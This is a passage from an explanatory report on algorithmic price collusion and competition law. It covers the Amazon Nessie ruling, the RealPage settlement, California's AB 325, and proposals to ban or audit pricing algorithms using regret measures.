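Whether Amazon had ended Nessie or only paused it became a legal issue. The FTC can seek an injunction when a company is breaking the law or is about to, and Amazon argued that neither applied because it had stopped using the tool. Judge John Chun rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). Under the case law there, past conduct is enough if it is likely to recur, and Chun held that the alleged history showed "capability and willingness" to switch Nessie back on. Amazon's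 easy control over the software therefore counted against the company, though proof that it had deleted the model might have helped.

Amazon also argued that it had set only its own prices, and that other stores' uncoordinated reactions couldn't make this illegal. Chun relied on a 1984 appeal ruling that similar pricing by competitors isn't unlawful in itself. Without an agreement, there must be some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Chun found that the FTC had alleged such a purpose. At that stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so Chun did not decide whether Amazon actually had that purpose.

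The law firm BCLP describes the ruling as the first in over 40 years in which a federal court upheld a claim of this type, based on the FTC Act alone. The ruling may be of limited use against learning algorithms that arrive at high prices by themselves. Amazon's staff allegedly wrote down what they were trying to do, whereas the owner of a Q-learner may have only programmed it to seek profit.

Chun did reject New Jersey's argument that Nessie's prices were unconscionable under the state's consumer law. According to Legal Newsline, he reasoned in part that Amazon used Nessie to charge prices other stores would match. That reasoning is a little awkward, because Nessie's alleged purpose was to get other stores to match its prices.

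In April 2025, Chun confirmed that the FTC can ask the court for a permanent injunction without first holding its own proceeding, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon loses effort to dodge federal antitrust charges*. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the provision the FTC is using doesn't allow courts to award money. If the FTC wins the Nessie claim, the ruling would therefore restrict what Amazon does in the future but wouldn't make it pay back the alleged billion dollars. The states are seeking money separately.

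The trial was originally due in October 2026 (Fortune, 2024) but is now set for 29 March 2027, and Chun will decide it without a jury (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). In October 2026 Amazon and the FTC disagreed over whether to keep that date, because a California judge had called a January start for another trial against Amazon unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Both sides have also asked Chun for rulings that could narrow the case, and the last replies are due on 23 December.

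If the trial starts in March, it will be about eight years after Amazon last used Nessie. Costs, products and rivals' software will have changed so much that nobody is likely to know which prices, if any, are still higher because of Nessie.

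## RealPage and the current law on pricing software

Amazon built Nessie for its own use, whereas RealPage, a Texas company, supplies rent-setting software to landlords across the United States, many of whom compete for the same tenants. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage under competition law, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords to the suit. Much of what is publicly known about the software comes from the amended complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes many internal documents, but its claims are allegations, and RealPage settled with the department before trial.

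### How the software set rents

The complaint concentrates on two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Together they covered about 3 million apartments but drew on private data from more than 16 million, because landlords who used RealPage's other software had also agreed to share their data. This data included applications, discounts, lease end dates and the rents tenants had agreed to pay, whereas public listings showed only advertised rents.

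AIRM allegedly used competitors' private data at three stages. RealPage first trained its models on millions of leases to predict supply and demand, and applied what they learned to clients across the country. It retrained the models three or four times a year, so they stayed fixed for three or four months at a time, although AIRM's recommendations changed every night as new data came in.

In the second stage, the software recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building). It checked whether the building was filling up on schedule and estimated how many tenants a higher rent would drive away. It also factored in rents at similar buildings nearby. If those rents rose, it recommended an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

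The third stage turned that figure into a price for each apartment, start date and lease length. If too many leases would end in the same month, the software raised the price of a lease ending then, to avoid having too many empty apartments at once. This adjustment could never lower a price. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the adjustment also took account of when competitors' leases would end. According to the Justice Department, the software did this even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent. An override therefore changed only the figure that went into the third stage.

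### Easy to accept, slow to refuse

Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to refuse them one at a time, with a written reason for each. The reason had to be something the model had no data on, such as renovations in the building, rather than just a preference for another rent. A RealPage adviser read the reason and, if unconvinced, referred the dispute to the manager's boss. In the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, entering a different price only required opening another browser tab.

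Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within limits, which were 3% a day and 8% a week by default. If the software kept recommending the maximum, a rent of $1,500 would pass $2,000 in four weeks without anyone approving it. RealPage allegedly trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to switch the feature on with a limit of 0%, so that the software accepted nothing. The advisers then only had to persuade them to widen the limit.

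Between 2017 and mid-2023, landlords' final rents for new leases were within 1% of the software's recommendation 40% to 50% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The Justice Department presents these figures as evidence of strong influence, but the second is weaker evidence than it seems, because 5% of a $2,000 rent is $100 a month, and a manager who ignored the software and kept the previous day's rent would often have been that close.

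Some managers noticed that the recommendations looked wrong. In May 2022, a landlord complained that AIRM recommended raising rents even though the building was heading for a shortfall in leases. The cause was a guardrail called revenue protection. When the software predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, it lowered the target and looked for the most profitable rent for fewer tenants. Landlords couldn't turn this off. The adviser suggested that the landlord aim to fill fewer apartments, which the software was already doing.

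### The allegations and RealPage's defence

The department accused the landlords and RealPage of two illegal agreements, one to share private data and the other to align their pricing by using the software as RealPage had designed it. Neither claim requires that two landlords agreed on a particular rent. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, in which RealPage estimated its own share at 80% or more.

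Some of the evidence concerns competitors talking to each other directly rather than through software. In January 2018, a director at the landlord Willow Bridge asked a counterpart at Greystar how Greystar used automatic acceptance. The Greystar director replied with the company's standard daily and weekly limits on how far rents could move before a person looked at them.

RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said that the company's past use of competitors' data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, partly because rents in signed leases are typically lower than advertised ones. This is plausible if, for example, nearby buildings advertise apartments at $2,000 but sign leases at $1,900 after discounts. Software that matches a building's rents to its neighbours' will recommend $1,900 if it uses data from the leases and $2,000 if it uses only the advertisements.

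But sharing signed rents also makes quiet discounts less useful, because a landlord who cuts rents to fill a building has less time to win tenants before competitors react. The defence also doesn't explain the software's guardrails, which allegedly stopped it from recommending less than a minimum calculated from competitors' rents but let it exceed the corresponding maximum.

The complaint contains less evidence on how much rents rose. One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar, and had "brought the rest of the Comps rents up with us", meaning rents at comparable buildings. Without a comparison with similar areas where nobody used the software, we can't tell how much of the increase the software caused.

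### What the settlement restricts

The Justice Department and RealPage filed their settlement on 24 November 2025. Dixon (2026) reported in May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it. The settlement includes no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, and RealPage says it had already been making the required changes for over a year. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement has separate terms for training the models and for running the software.

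**Training data.** RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Rents may be used to train only one of its three existing models, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. These three models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country. An existing model could therefore learn how tenants in Texas usually respond to a rent increase, but not how tenants in one Dallas suburb do. RealPage had 180 days to retrain any model that broke these rules.

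**Data used while the software runs.** RealPage may not use competitors' private data to produce a recommendation, with two main exceptions. If a building lacks two years of its own records and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data it collected before 30 September 2024.

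The wording seems to leave a third way for competitors' private data to enter the software, because the banned category excludes information about a competitor that a landlord types in. A manager who phones the building next door and enters its private rents could apparently still get a recommendation based on them, although RealPage couldn't pass them on to other landlords. In its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the department how much of this data RealPage may use, and why that is consistent with the settlement's aims.

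**Product features.** Most of the changes here remove a bias towards higher rents or return a choice to the landlord.

| Feature | How it allegedly worked | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Came with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Market range | Recommendations could go above competitors' range but not below it | Landlords can allow them to go as far below as above |
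| "Governor" | Passed on increases but held back many cuts | The same percentage limit in both directions, chosen by the landlord |
| Revenue protection | Aimed for fewer tenants when demand was weak | The software may not reduce the target number of leases, except by rounding |
| Sold-out mode | Recommended competitors' highest rent once a floor plan met its target | Only the building's own information |
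| Overrides | Required a reason, which could go to the manager's boss | RealPage may not impede or discourage them, or reward acceptance |

Symmetrical limits allow rent cuts without making them likely, because software designed to maximize revenue will still recommend a cut only when the cut is predicted to increase revenue.

A court-appointed monitor may examine the software's code, plain-language descriptions of that code, and documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how those models determine rents. The monitor may also interview staff and check whether private data are still reaching the software. The annual reports go to the government and stay confidential, except when used in legal proceedings.

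The monitor serves for three years, or up to four and a half if the department extends the term, while the settlement lasts seven years unless the department ends it early. If RealPage keeps retraining at its old pace, the monitor will see 9 to 12 rounds of retraining in three years, and about as many again could follow after the monitor has left. The department can still inspect the code during that later period if it chooses to.

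None of the monitor's listed tasks involves checking what happens to rents. Even if RealPage followed every rule, each landlord's software could read other landlords' advertisements every night and raise rents when theirs rose. The American Antitrust Institute also asked how the terms would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules". *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem.

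### Why the stages need separate rules

The settlement's categories of limits largely match the stages at which people can control pricing software. The limits on training data apply when the software is first programmed and when it is retrained. The limits on other data and on product features apply while the software is in use, when managers override prices and set guardrails.

A rule for one stage can't replace a rule for another. If the settlement had banned only the nightly use of competitors' data, RealPage could have trained a local model on their leases from last month, and every recommendation would have reflected much of the same information. If it had banned only training on that data, the software could still have looked up competitors' rents each night. If it had restricted both uses but not addressed overrides, a manager who thought a recommended rent was too high would still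 have had to argue with RealPage about it.

The settlement covers deployment and shutdown in less detail. RealPage doesn't have to test how a retrained model behaves against other landlords' software before launching it, and nobody has to switch the model off if rents reach a certain level. The Justice Department can ask the court for further measures within five years if it decides the settlement hasn't fully fixed the problem.

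Other cases over the same software have gone further in some respects. In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved nearly $360 million in settlements of renters' lawsuits (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Courthouse News), less than $9 for each of the roughly 820,000 apartments it manages nationwide. It also agreed not to use RealPage to set rents (WSOC-TV). A group of states is still suing RealPage and has asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims pointless (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

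### No agreement, usually no violation

Landlords using RealPage had signed contracts to share data, so the Justice Department could cite an agreement. There may be no comparable agreement when pricing algorithms reach high prices by themselves.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". If the owners of the two shops agree by phone to charge 10, they commit a crime. If each sees the other charging 10 and decides not to undercut that price, they probably break no law, although their customers pay the same.

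EU law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, without reaching an agreement. The category is broad, but the EU's Court of Justice has long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. Two Q-learners that respond only to each other's public prices closely resemble firms adapting in this way.

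The court applied the rule to shared software in a 2016 case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system for travel agencies. Its administrator messaged the agencies to announce a cap on online discounts, and changed the software so that a larger discount took extra steps. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless they had publicly distanced themselves from the cap, reported it or offered other evidence against the presumption. Sending the message wasn't enough to prove that an agency had read it. The extra steps resemble RealPage's treatment of overrides, but the outcome depended on what the agencies knew.

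Using the same supplier isn't enough by itself to break antitrust law in the US either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court considered Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. The hotels didn't have to follow its recommendations, and the guests who sued didn't claim that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. On appeal, the guests no longer argued that the hotels had conspired with each other. The court found that the separate licences didn't restrain trade.

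| Situation | Possible agreement | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents email each other and fix a price | The messages | Illegal if a court treats the messages as the owners' own |
| Landlords pool private data through RealPage | Their contracts and the way they used the software | The department alleged two illegal agreements, then settled |
| Hotels separately license the same software | Only each hotel's licence | Lawful in *Gibson*, without pooled data or a claimed conspiracy |
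| Two firms' separate algorithms learn to keep prices high | None | Probably lawful |
| One firm raises prices because it expects rivals to follow | None | Unsettled: a judge has let the FTC's claim over Nessie proceed |

### The case that existing law is enough

On the opposing reading, existing law is enough, because courts can find the agreement in the decision to buy the software rather than in the prices. A firm arguably joins a common plan when it signs up for software knowing that it is designed to avoid price wars and that its competitors have bought it too. In *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 case about cinemas, the Supreme Court held that competitors could conspire by each accepting the same proposal, knowing that the others had received it. The department's case against RealPage's landlords follows a similar idea.

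The FTC can also challenge pricing software under the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't always require an agreement, as the Nessie ruling showed. In guidelines from 2023, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction, so a firm can't escape liability for an illegal practice by blaming its software.

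These arguments work well when people knew what the software would do, as in RealPage, or if a firm chose a learning algorithm because a sales brochure promised an end to price wars. They are much weaker for the two managers in Harrington's story, neither of whom knew that the other had bought anything. Treating the algorithm as an employee doesn't help in that case either, because two employees who independently decided not to undercut each other wouldn't have broken the law.

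### California's AB 325

California changed its competition law with AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. The act defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, including software, that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or other commercial term. The definition doesn't distinguish between private and public data, so a tool that only uses data from competitors' websites can qualify. This makes the definition wider than the restrictions in the RealPage settlement.

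The act prohibits using or distributing an algorithm that meets the definition only if this is part of a conspiracy that restrains trade, which was already illegal, or if the user or distributor coerces somebody into adopting the recommended price or term. The coercion prohibition goes further because it doesn't mention a conspiracy between competitors.

The act doesn't define coercion, however. A supplier that cancels a landlord's contract for refusing a recommendation would presumably be coercing the landlord. It's less clear that requiring a written reason for the refusal and phoning the manager's boss, as RealPage allegedly did, is coercion. A court might consider it only pressure, especially since the landlord had chosen to buy the advisory service.

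AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's competition law has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy later. The change could matter a great deal for pricing software, because customers can see that prices moved together but can't see the code or the contracts until a court orders the other side to hand them over.

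The outcome of the California lawsuit over petrol pricing software may depend on what data the software received and what its supplier told customers. If the stations knowingly pooled private data, the case would look like RealPage. If each bought software that read public prices, the plaintiffs would need other evidence of a conspiracy or coercion.

The act does not cover algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. If two firms each write their own Q-learner, they are not using a common algorithm. If they buy the same one and it learns from public data to keep prices high, the algorithm is common, but the act still does not apply because nobody has conspired or coerced anyone.

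### Who answers for software that changed

A firm's liability under competition law usually depends on what it agreed to or knew. If its pricing software changes after adoption, what the firm agreed to or knew depends on the date considered.

RealPage's software has a sold-out mode that applies once a floor plan meets its target. In the older version, this mode aimed for 95% of the highest rent the building had recently achieved. According to the Justice Department, RealPage changed this in 2022 to 100% of the highest competitor's rent. If a building's highest recent rent was $1,700 and its most expensive competitor charged $2,000, the change would have raised the recommended rent from $1,615 to $2,000. A landlord who bought the software in 2020 and never changed a setting could have received a recommendation $385 higher because of a decision made at RealPage.

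The supplier is the obvious party to hold responsible for such a change because it wrote the new rule, knew which competing landlords would receive it and could have withdrawn it for all of them. EU law can already apply to a company that helps others run a cartel, even if it doesn't sell the product itself, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2015 in a case about the consultancy AC-Treuhand. But the supplier is liable only if it knows what it is contributing to. If retraining changes the software's behaviour in a way the supplier didn't plan or notice, the supplier is more like the managers in Harrington's story.

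The landlord's responsibility is less clear. In another 2016 case, *VM Remonts*, the EU court considered when a firm is liable for what an independent contractor does with the firm's competitors. The firm is liable if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. The third condition is the most useful for pricing software, because a firm can't protect itself by never reading the supplier's announcements. After the publicity about RealPage, a landlord would struggle to say that it couldn't have foreseen the risk of pooling private rents. A shop could make that argument much more easily if its repricing tool started to avoid price wars after an update.

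Defendants in the US cases include both the supplier of the pricing software and its users. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, allegedly broke the law by sharing its data and adopting software that it understood would probably align rents. The Justice Department didn't need to show that Willow Bridge had written or inspected any of the code (*Competitive Impact Statement* (2026)).

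Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), a settlement proposed in July, the landlord Willow Bridge would have to check outside pricing software before using it. It would have to notify the department 30 days in advance and obtain a certificate from the supplier covering the data the software uses, how the supplier trained it and whether it limits rent cuts. RealPage's own settlement lacks this control at deployment.

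Willow Bridge's own standard rules out software trained on competitors' private data of any age, but an exception lets the landlord also use software that meets the looser standard in RealPage's settlement. RealPage itself needs no certificate. This exemption is defensible while a monitor is examining RealPage's code, but less so once the monitor leaves.

The proposed settlement would also forbid Willow Bridge from agreeing with competitors on which software to use. The Justice Department says that in June 2021, Willow Bridge's head of revenue management suggested to Greystar that the two companies persuade a shared client to move all its buildings to AIRM. A landlord that helps choose a competitor's software can much less credibly claim that it didn't expect what the two programs do together.

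Certificates can also go out of date. Willow Bridge's top lawyer would have to confirm every year that its software still met the requirements, but a supplier that retrains as often as RealPage did could release three or four versions between confirmations. A contract could require the supplier to announce every retraining and rule change, and to let the customer keep the old version until somebody has tested the new one. That would make the supplier responsible for changes it hid and the customer responsible for changes it accepted.

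Suppose instead that nobody hides anything. Two firms buy different algorithms, each supplier describes its product honestly, and after a year of learning from public prices, both firms charge well above the competitive level. Under current US and EU law, probably neither the suppliers nor the firms would be liable. Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms themselves, whether or not anyone made an agreement.

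## Proposals to test and restrict pricing algorithms

Courts usually require an agreement before they punish firms for high prices. Harrington traces this to a practical problem that Judge Stephen Breyer raised, the lack of a "judicially enforceable remedy" for high prices alone. When managers set prices, a plan to punish price cuts exists only in their heads, and a court can't reliably infer it from prices. Harrington argues that software is different because its pricing rule is stored in a computer, where an authority can examine it.

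Other proposals concern a firm's prices rather than its code. One is to audit the prices it has charged, and another is to limit how often it may change them.

### Banning algorithms with certain properties

Harrington wants competition law to ban certain pricing algorithms per se, meaning that using one is illegal whatever the firm's reasons. An authority would only have to show that the algorithm has a forbidden property. It wouldn't need to find a message between competitors or show that a manager knew what the software was doing. The two managers in Harrington's story could therefore be liable.

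The obvious rule would forbid the rewards and punishments that sustain collusion. In the example of the two shops, each could still charge 10 or 8, but its software couldn't base today's price on what the other shop charged before. The rule would ban "Charge 10 until the other shop undercuts, then charge 8 forever" but allow "Always charge 10", which the other shop could simply undercut. Harrington doesn't recommend this exact rule for real markets, where firms have good reasons to look at rivals' prices, such as predicting their own sales.

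The proposal depends on whether a ban can separate harmful properties from useful ones. Pricing software helps a firm estimate demand, react quickly to changes and tailor prices to customers. None of this requires influencing what a rival charges later, and some of it makes collusion harder. Random price experiments disrupt a stable high price, for instance, and rivals can't easily monitor personalised prices. Harrington measures how well a ban separates the two with a likelihood ratio:

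likelihood ratio = share of collusive algorithms the ban catches ÷ share of competitive algorithms it catches

Suppose a ban catches 80% of collusive algorithms and 5% of competitive ones. If 100 of the 1,000 algorithms in use are collusive, the ban catches 80 of them and 45 of the 900 competitive ones. More than a third of the firms caught would have done nothing harmful, and under a per se rule they couldn't defend themselves by showing that their prices were competitive.

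Nobody has yet drawn up a list of forbidden properties. To create one, Harrington proposes running learning algorithms in simulated markets and looking for properties that appear when the resulting prices are high but not when they are competitive. Researchers would then rerun the simulations with those properties blocked, to check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices don't change.

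An early experiment by Calvano and colleagues shows what the first step might produce. With two sellers and two prices, Q-learners settled on the low price in every situation 18.3% of the time. In 43% of periods, they used a rule that punished a price cut with one round of low prices. Such a rule covers only four situations, so it is easy to read, but few real pricing algorithms are that simple.

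### Evidence from code and tests

An authority could look for a forbidden property by reading the algorithm's code or by feeding it data and checking the prices it sets. Reading works for a Q-learner, whose table shows its price in each situation. Reading reveals little about a neural network, so Harrington expects authorities to rely mostly on tests. A tester can't try every combination of costs, demand and past prices, but could vary only the rival's price and hold the other inputs fixed.

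The results may be hard to interpret, because a competitive firm also lowers its price when a rival does. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the most profitable single-round reply to a rival at 1.70 is about 1.57. After a forced price cut, their algorithms typically replied with about 1.54. The difference is smaller than one step on the algorithms' price grid, so a tester who saw only that reply could easily mistake punishment for competition, or the reverse. In later experiments, algorithms made a similar cut after a forced price rise, which makes a single test even less conclusive.

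The algorithm may also have changed by the time anyone tests it. Suppose prices rise in January, customers complain in June and the authority gets the software in December. If the algorithm has kept learning, the December test may reveal little about how it set prices in January. The authority could clear a guilty firm, or blame a firm for the earlier prices when its algorithm changed only in November.

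Harrington thinks the properties that matter may stay fairly stable even while an algorithm keeps adjusting. This seems plausible for Q-learners once they have settled, but less so for software like RealPage's, which the company retrained three or four times a year. Harrington also suggests programming the algorithm to test itself periodically for forbidden properties and, where feasible, to avoid adopting them. Managers could then tell whether they were complying.

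Firms could also keep old versions of their pricing algorithms. The table of a Q-learner like those of Calvano and colleagues holds 3,375 numbers, so saving it every day would take almost no storage. A firm that rents a language model usually can't save the model itself, only its instructions, notes and answers. An authority testing a saved version might also need the rival's version from the same date, because frozen Q-learners charged much lower prices against unfamiliar opponents.

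Harrington suggests the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition as a legal basis. The FTC guidelines in force at the time called for weighing an algorithm's benefits against its harm, which would make the rule weaker than a per se ban. The judge in the Nessie case has since allowed a claim under the act that did not require an agreement, but did so partly because of Amazon's alleged purpose, which two unwitting managers would not have.

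### Measuring missed profit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object to both kinds of evidence. Reading code takes expensive experts and may expose trade secrets. Testing covers only a tiny share of the situations an algorithm will meet, and software can behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. They would instead audit what the algorithm did in the real market, by calculating its regret:

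regret = the largest value, over all prices p, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have made at price p, given its rivals' actual prices in that round. That profit is the price minus the unit cost, times the number of units sold. The sum adds up the missed profit over all rounds.

If both shops charge 10 for 100 rounds, each earns 500 a round. A shop that had charged 8 instead would have earned 800, so its regret of 300 a round exceeds any sensible limit and it fails the test. If both charge 8, each earns 400 and would have earned nothing by charging 10, so each has zero regret and passes. A shop can always pass by charging 8, because that gives it no regret whatever the other shop does.

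This plain measure can miss high prices when a seller has useful information. For example, a hotel might have no costs and equal numbers of busy and quiet nights. It recognises the busy nights and charges €100 on those and €60 on quiet ones.

| Price | Rooms sold on a busy night | Rooms sold on a quiet night | Average profit if charged every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | 80 | 60 | €4,200 |
| €90 | 80 | 10 | €4,050 |
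| €100 | 50 | 0 | €2,500 |

The hotel earns €5,000 on busy nights and €3,600 on quiet ones, an average of €4,300. No single price would have earned that much on average, so the hotel passes the plain test. But it would have earned €7,200 on busy nights by charging €90. If the hotel is keeping its busy-night price at €100 because a rival does the same, the plain test does not detect this.

Calibrated regret fixes this by checking each price separately:

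calibrated regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

A replacement rule swaps each price the seller charged for another one, or leaves it alone. Here the best rule replaces €100 with €90. It adds €2,200 a night on half the nights, so calibrated regret averages €1,100 a night and the hotel fails the audit. The audit still lets hotels charge more on busy nights, even if they all do so together, as long as each price was close to the best one for the nights when the hotel charged it.

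*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives another reason to prefer calibrated regret. It describes a constructed market in which a seller with no special information steers a common type of learning algorithm into high prices, while plain regret shrinks towards zero for both sellers. Calibrated regret can't shrink to zero for both while prices stay that high.

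### Sales at prices nobody charged

An auditor can see how many units a shop sold at a price of 10, but not how many it would have sold at 8. The 2024 audit therefore works only if the software sometimes tries other prices. It also needs a record of the price and sales in each round, and of the probability the software gave to every price.

If the software charges 8 in 5% of rounds and sells 100 units each time, the auditor divides 100 by 0.05 and counts 2,000 units for each of those rounds. The other rounds count as zero, so the average over all rounds is 100, which is the correct sales figure for a price of 8. But when the software rarely tries a price, the estimate depends on a few very large numbers and needs many rounds to become reliable.

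The original audit required every permitted price to have some chance of being chosen in every round. With 15 prices and a minimum chance of 1% each, a seller could comply simply by picking a price at random in 15% of rounds, but this could be costly. The refined audit drops the requirement and assumes that sales at an untried price would have been as high as the data allow. They can't exceed sales at any lower price that the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that the whole market would have bought.

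A shop that always charges 10 still shows a regret of 300, because the auditor assumes that all 100 buyers would have come at 8. But a competitive shop can also show regret. If it always charges 8 and sells 50 units, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that it could have sold 50 units at 10 and earned 100 more. Under a strict limit, this shop would fail despite having no true regret. It can show that it has none by occasionally charging 10 and selling nothing. Doing so once every 100 rounds costs it an average of 4 a round.

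### Sellers that look expensive to run

The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs, and usually has only a range. Hartline and colleagues favor the seller by using whichever cost in the range produces the least regret. In the two-shop example, a shop that charges 10 when its rival also charges 10 has a regret of 300 − 50c, where c is the cost per unit. At a cost of 6, its regret is zero, because it would earn 200 a round either by staying at 10 or by undercutting to 8. If the auditor considers a cost of 6 plausible, the shop passes, even though its true cost is zero.

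The same thing happened in a simulation with two Q-learners that used their true costs, 0.1 and 0.2, so neither seller had lied about costs. The algorithms mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the range of costs the auditor allows includes 0.3.

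To close this gap, an authority would have to investigate which costs are reasonable in that industry. Hartline and colleagues also suggest requiring software from outside suppliers to record the costs the seller enters. Their method assumes that a seller's costs stay fixed throughout the audit, which would be a serious problem for petrol, where the wholesale price changes constantly.

### Millions of rounds

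The audit passes sellers whose regret is below a limit r and fails those above 2r, each with a chance of error of at most α. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

where k is the number of permitted prices and π is the smallest probability the software gives to any price it uses. The limit r is per potential buyer. Halving it quadruples the number of rounds.

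For the two shops, with a limit of 100 a round (1 per buyer), a 5% chance of error and a 5% minimum probability, the formula gives about 1.8 million rounds. That would take 3.4 years at one price a minute, or about 545 years for a German petrol station that changes its price nine times a day.

The formula covers the worst case, so an audit might work with much less data. Even so, Hartline and colleagues say the method suits online markets with frequent sales and plenty of data. Longer records also dilute short periods of high prices. With a limit of 100, a shop could charge the same high price of 10 as its rival for a third of the rounds and probably still pass the audit.

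Software that doesn't optimize can also fail the audit without colluding. Hartline and colleagues aren't worried about this, because firms buy pricing software to make money and good algorithms are easy to get. But most small online sellers still use fixed rules, and a rule that its owner hasn't revised for a year might have high regret because of neglect. An audit that applied to everyone would punish that owner along with the colluders.

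### What a safe harbour would offer

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) briefly suggests a safe harbour that would protect firms from liability if their algorithms pass statistical tests on data from their actual use.

A safe harbour would give firms more certainty than a ban like Harrington's, under which an algorithm might acquire a forbidden property without anyone noticing. A firm that kept the records and passed the audit could stop worrying about the period audited. Suppliers would have a reason to build record-keeping into their products, and firms with simple fixed-rule software could decide that an audit wasn't worth the trouble.

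The protection should cover only the period in the record. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the competitive one runs, the seller passes, because the audit covers only what happened. Auditing the record avoids testing a different version from the one that set the prices, but it provides no assurance about future pricing.

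A safe harbour would also have to exclude cases with other evidence of collusion. If two firms' language-model agents had agreed on a price by email, a passing score shouldn't protect the firms, especially since assuming a high cost can produce a passing score.

### High prices without threats

An audit that covers only some sellers can leave prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, studies a market in which one seller launches an algorithm that is guaranteed to end up with almost no regret. A rival then chooses its own pricing to maximize its profit against that algorithm.

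To see how this can go wrong, suppose the two shops can now charge any price up to 10, in steps of 0.10. Shop A launches its learning algorithm first. Shop B then installs software that ignores A and charges either 10 or 5 each round, at random with equal probability.

If A charges 4.90, it wins all 100 buyers every round and earns 490. If it charges 9.90, it wins them only in the half of rounds when B charges 10, but earns an average of 495. A's algorithm therefore learns to charge 9.90. B sells at 5 in the other half and earns an average of 250. Buyers pay 7.45 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

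B could earn 980 in a single round by charging 9.80. If it kept doing that, A's algorithm would learn to undercut it and prices would start to fall, even though neither shop's software contains a rule for punishing the other. B earns more in the long run by leaving A a reason to charge high prices.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this holds generally. In the markets they model, if the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit. Their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least about 74% of the monopoly level. With some such pairs of algorithms, neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm.

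A ban on rewards and punishments would miss B, whose prices don't depend on A's. The audit would catch B, because it earns 250 when it could have earned 980 against A's actual price. Hartline and colleagues make this point in reply. If every seller has to keep its calibrated regret close to zero, these high prices can't last.

However, a voluntary safe harbour wouldn't be enough. Shop A would pass and gain protection while charging 9.90, but Shop B would not apply, and nothing would change for buyers unless failing the audit were illegal in itself. B might not be acting deliberately. Hartline points out that a seller leading prices up looks the same as one that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good idea. The audit classes both as uncompetitive, which protects buyers but makes a failing score poor evidence of intent.

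### What learning algorithms can and cannot reach

Another possible remedy is to stop algorithms from passing information to each other, even through their prices. Hartline and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that a complete ban would also prevent the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices.

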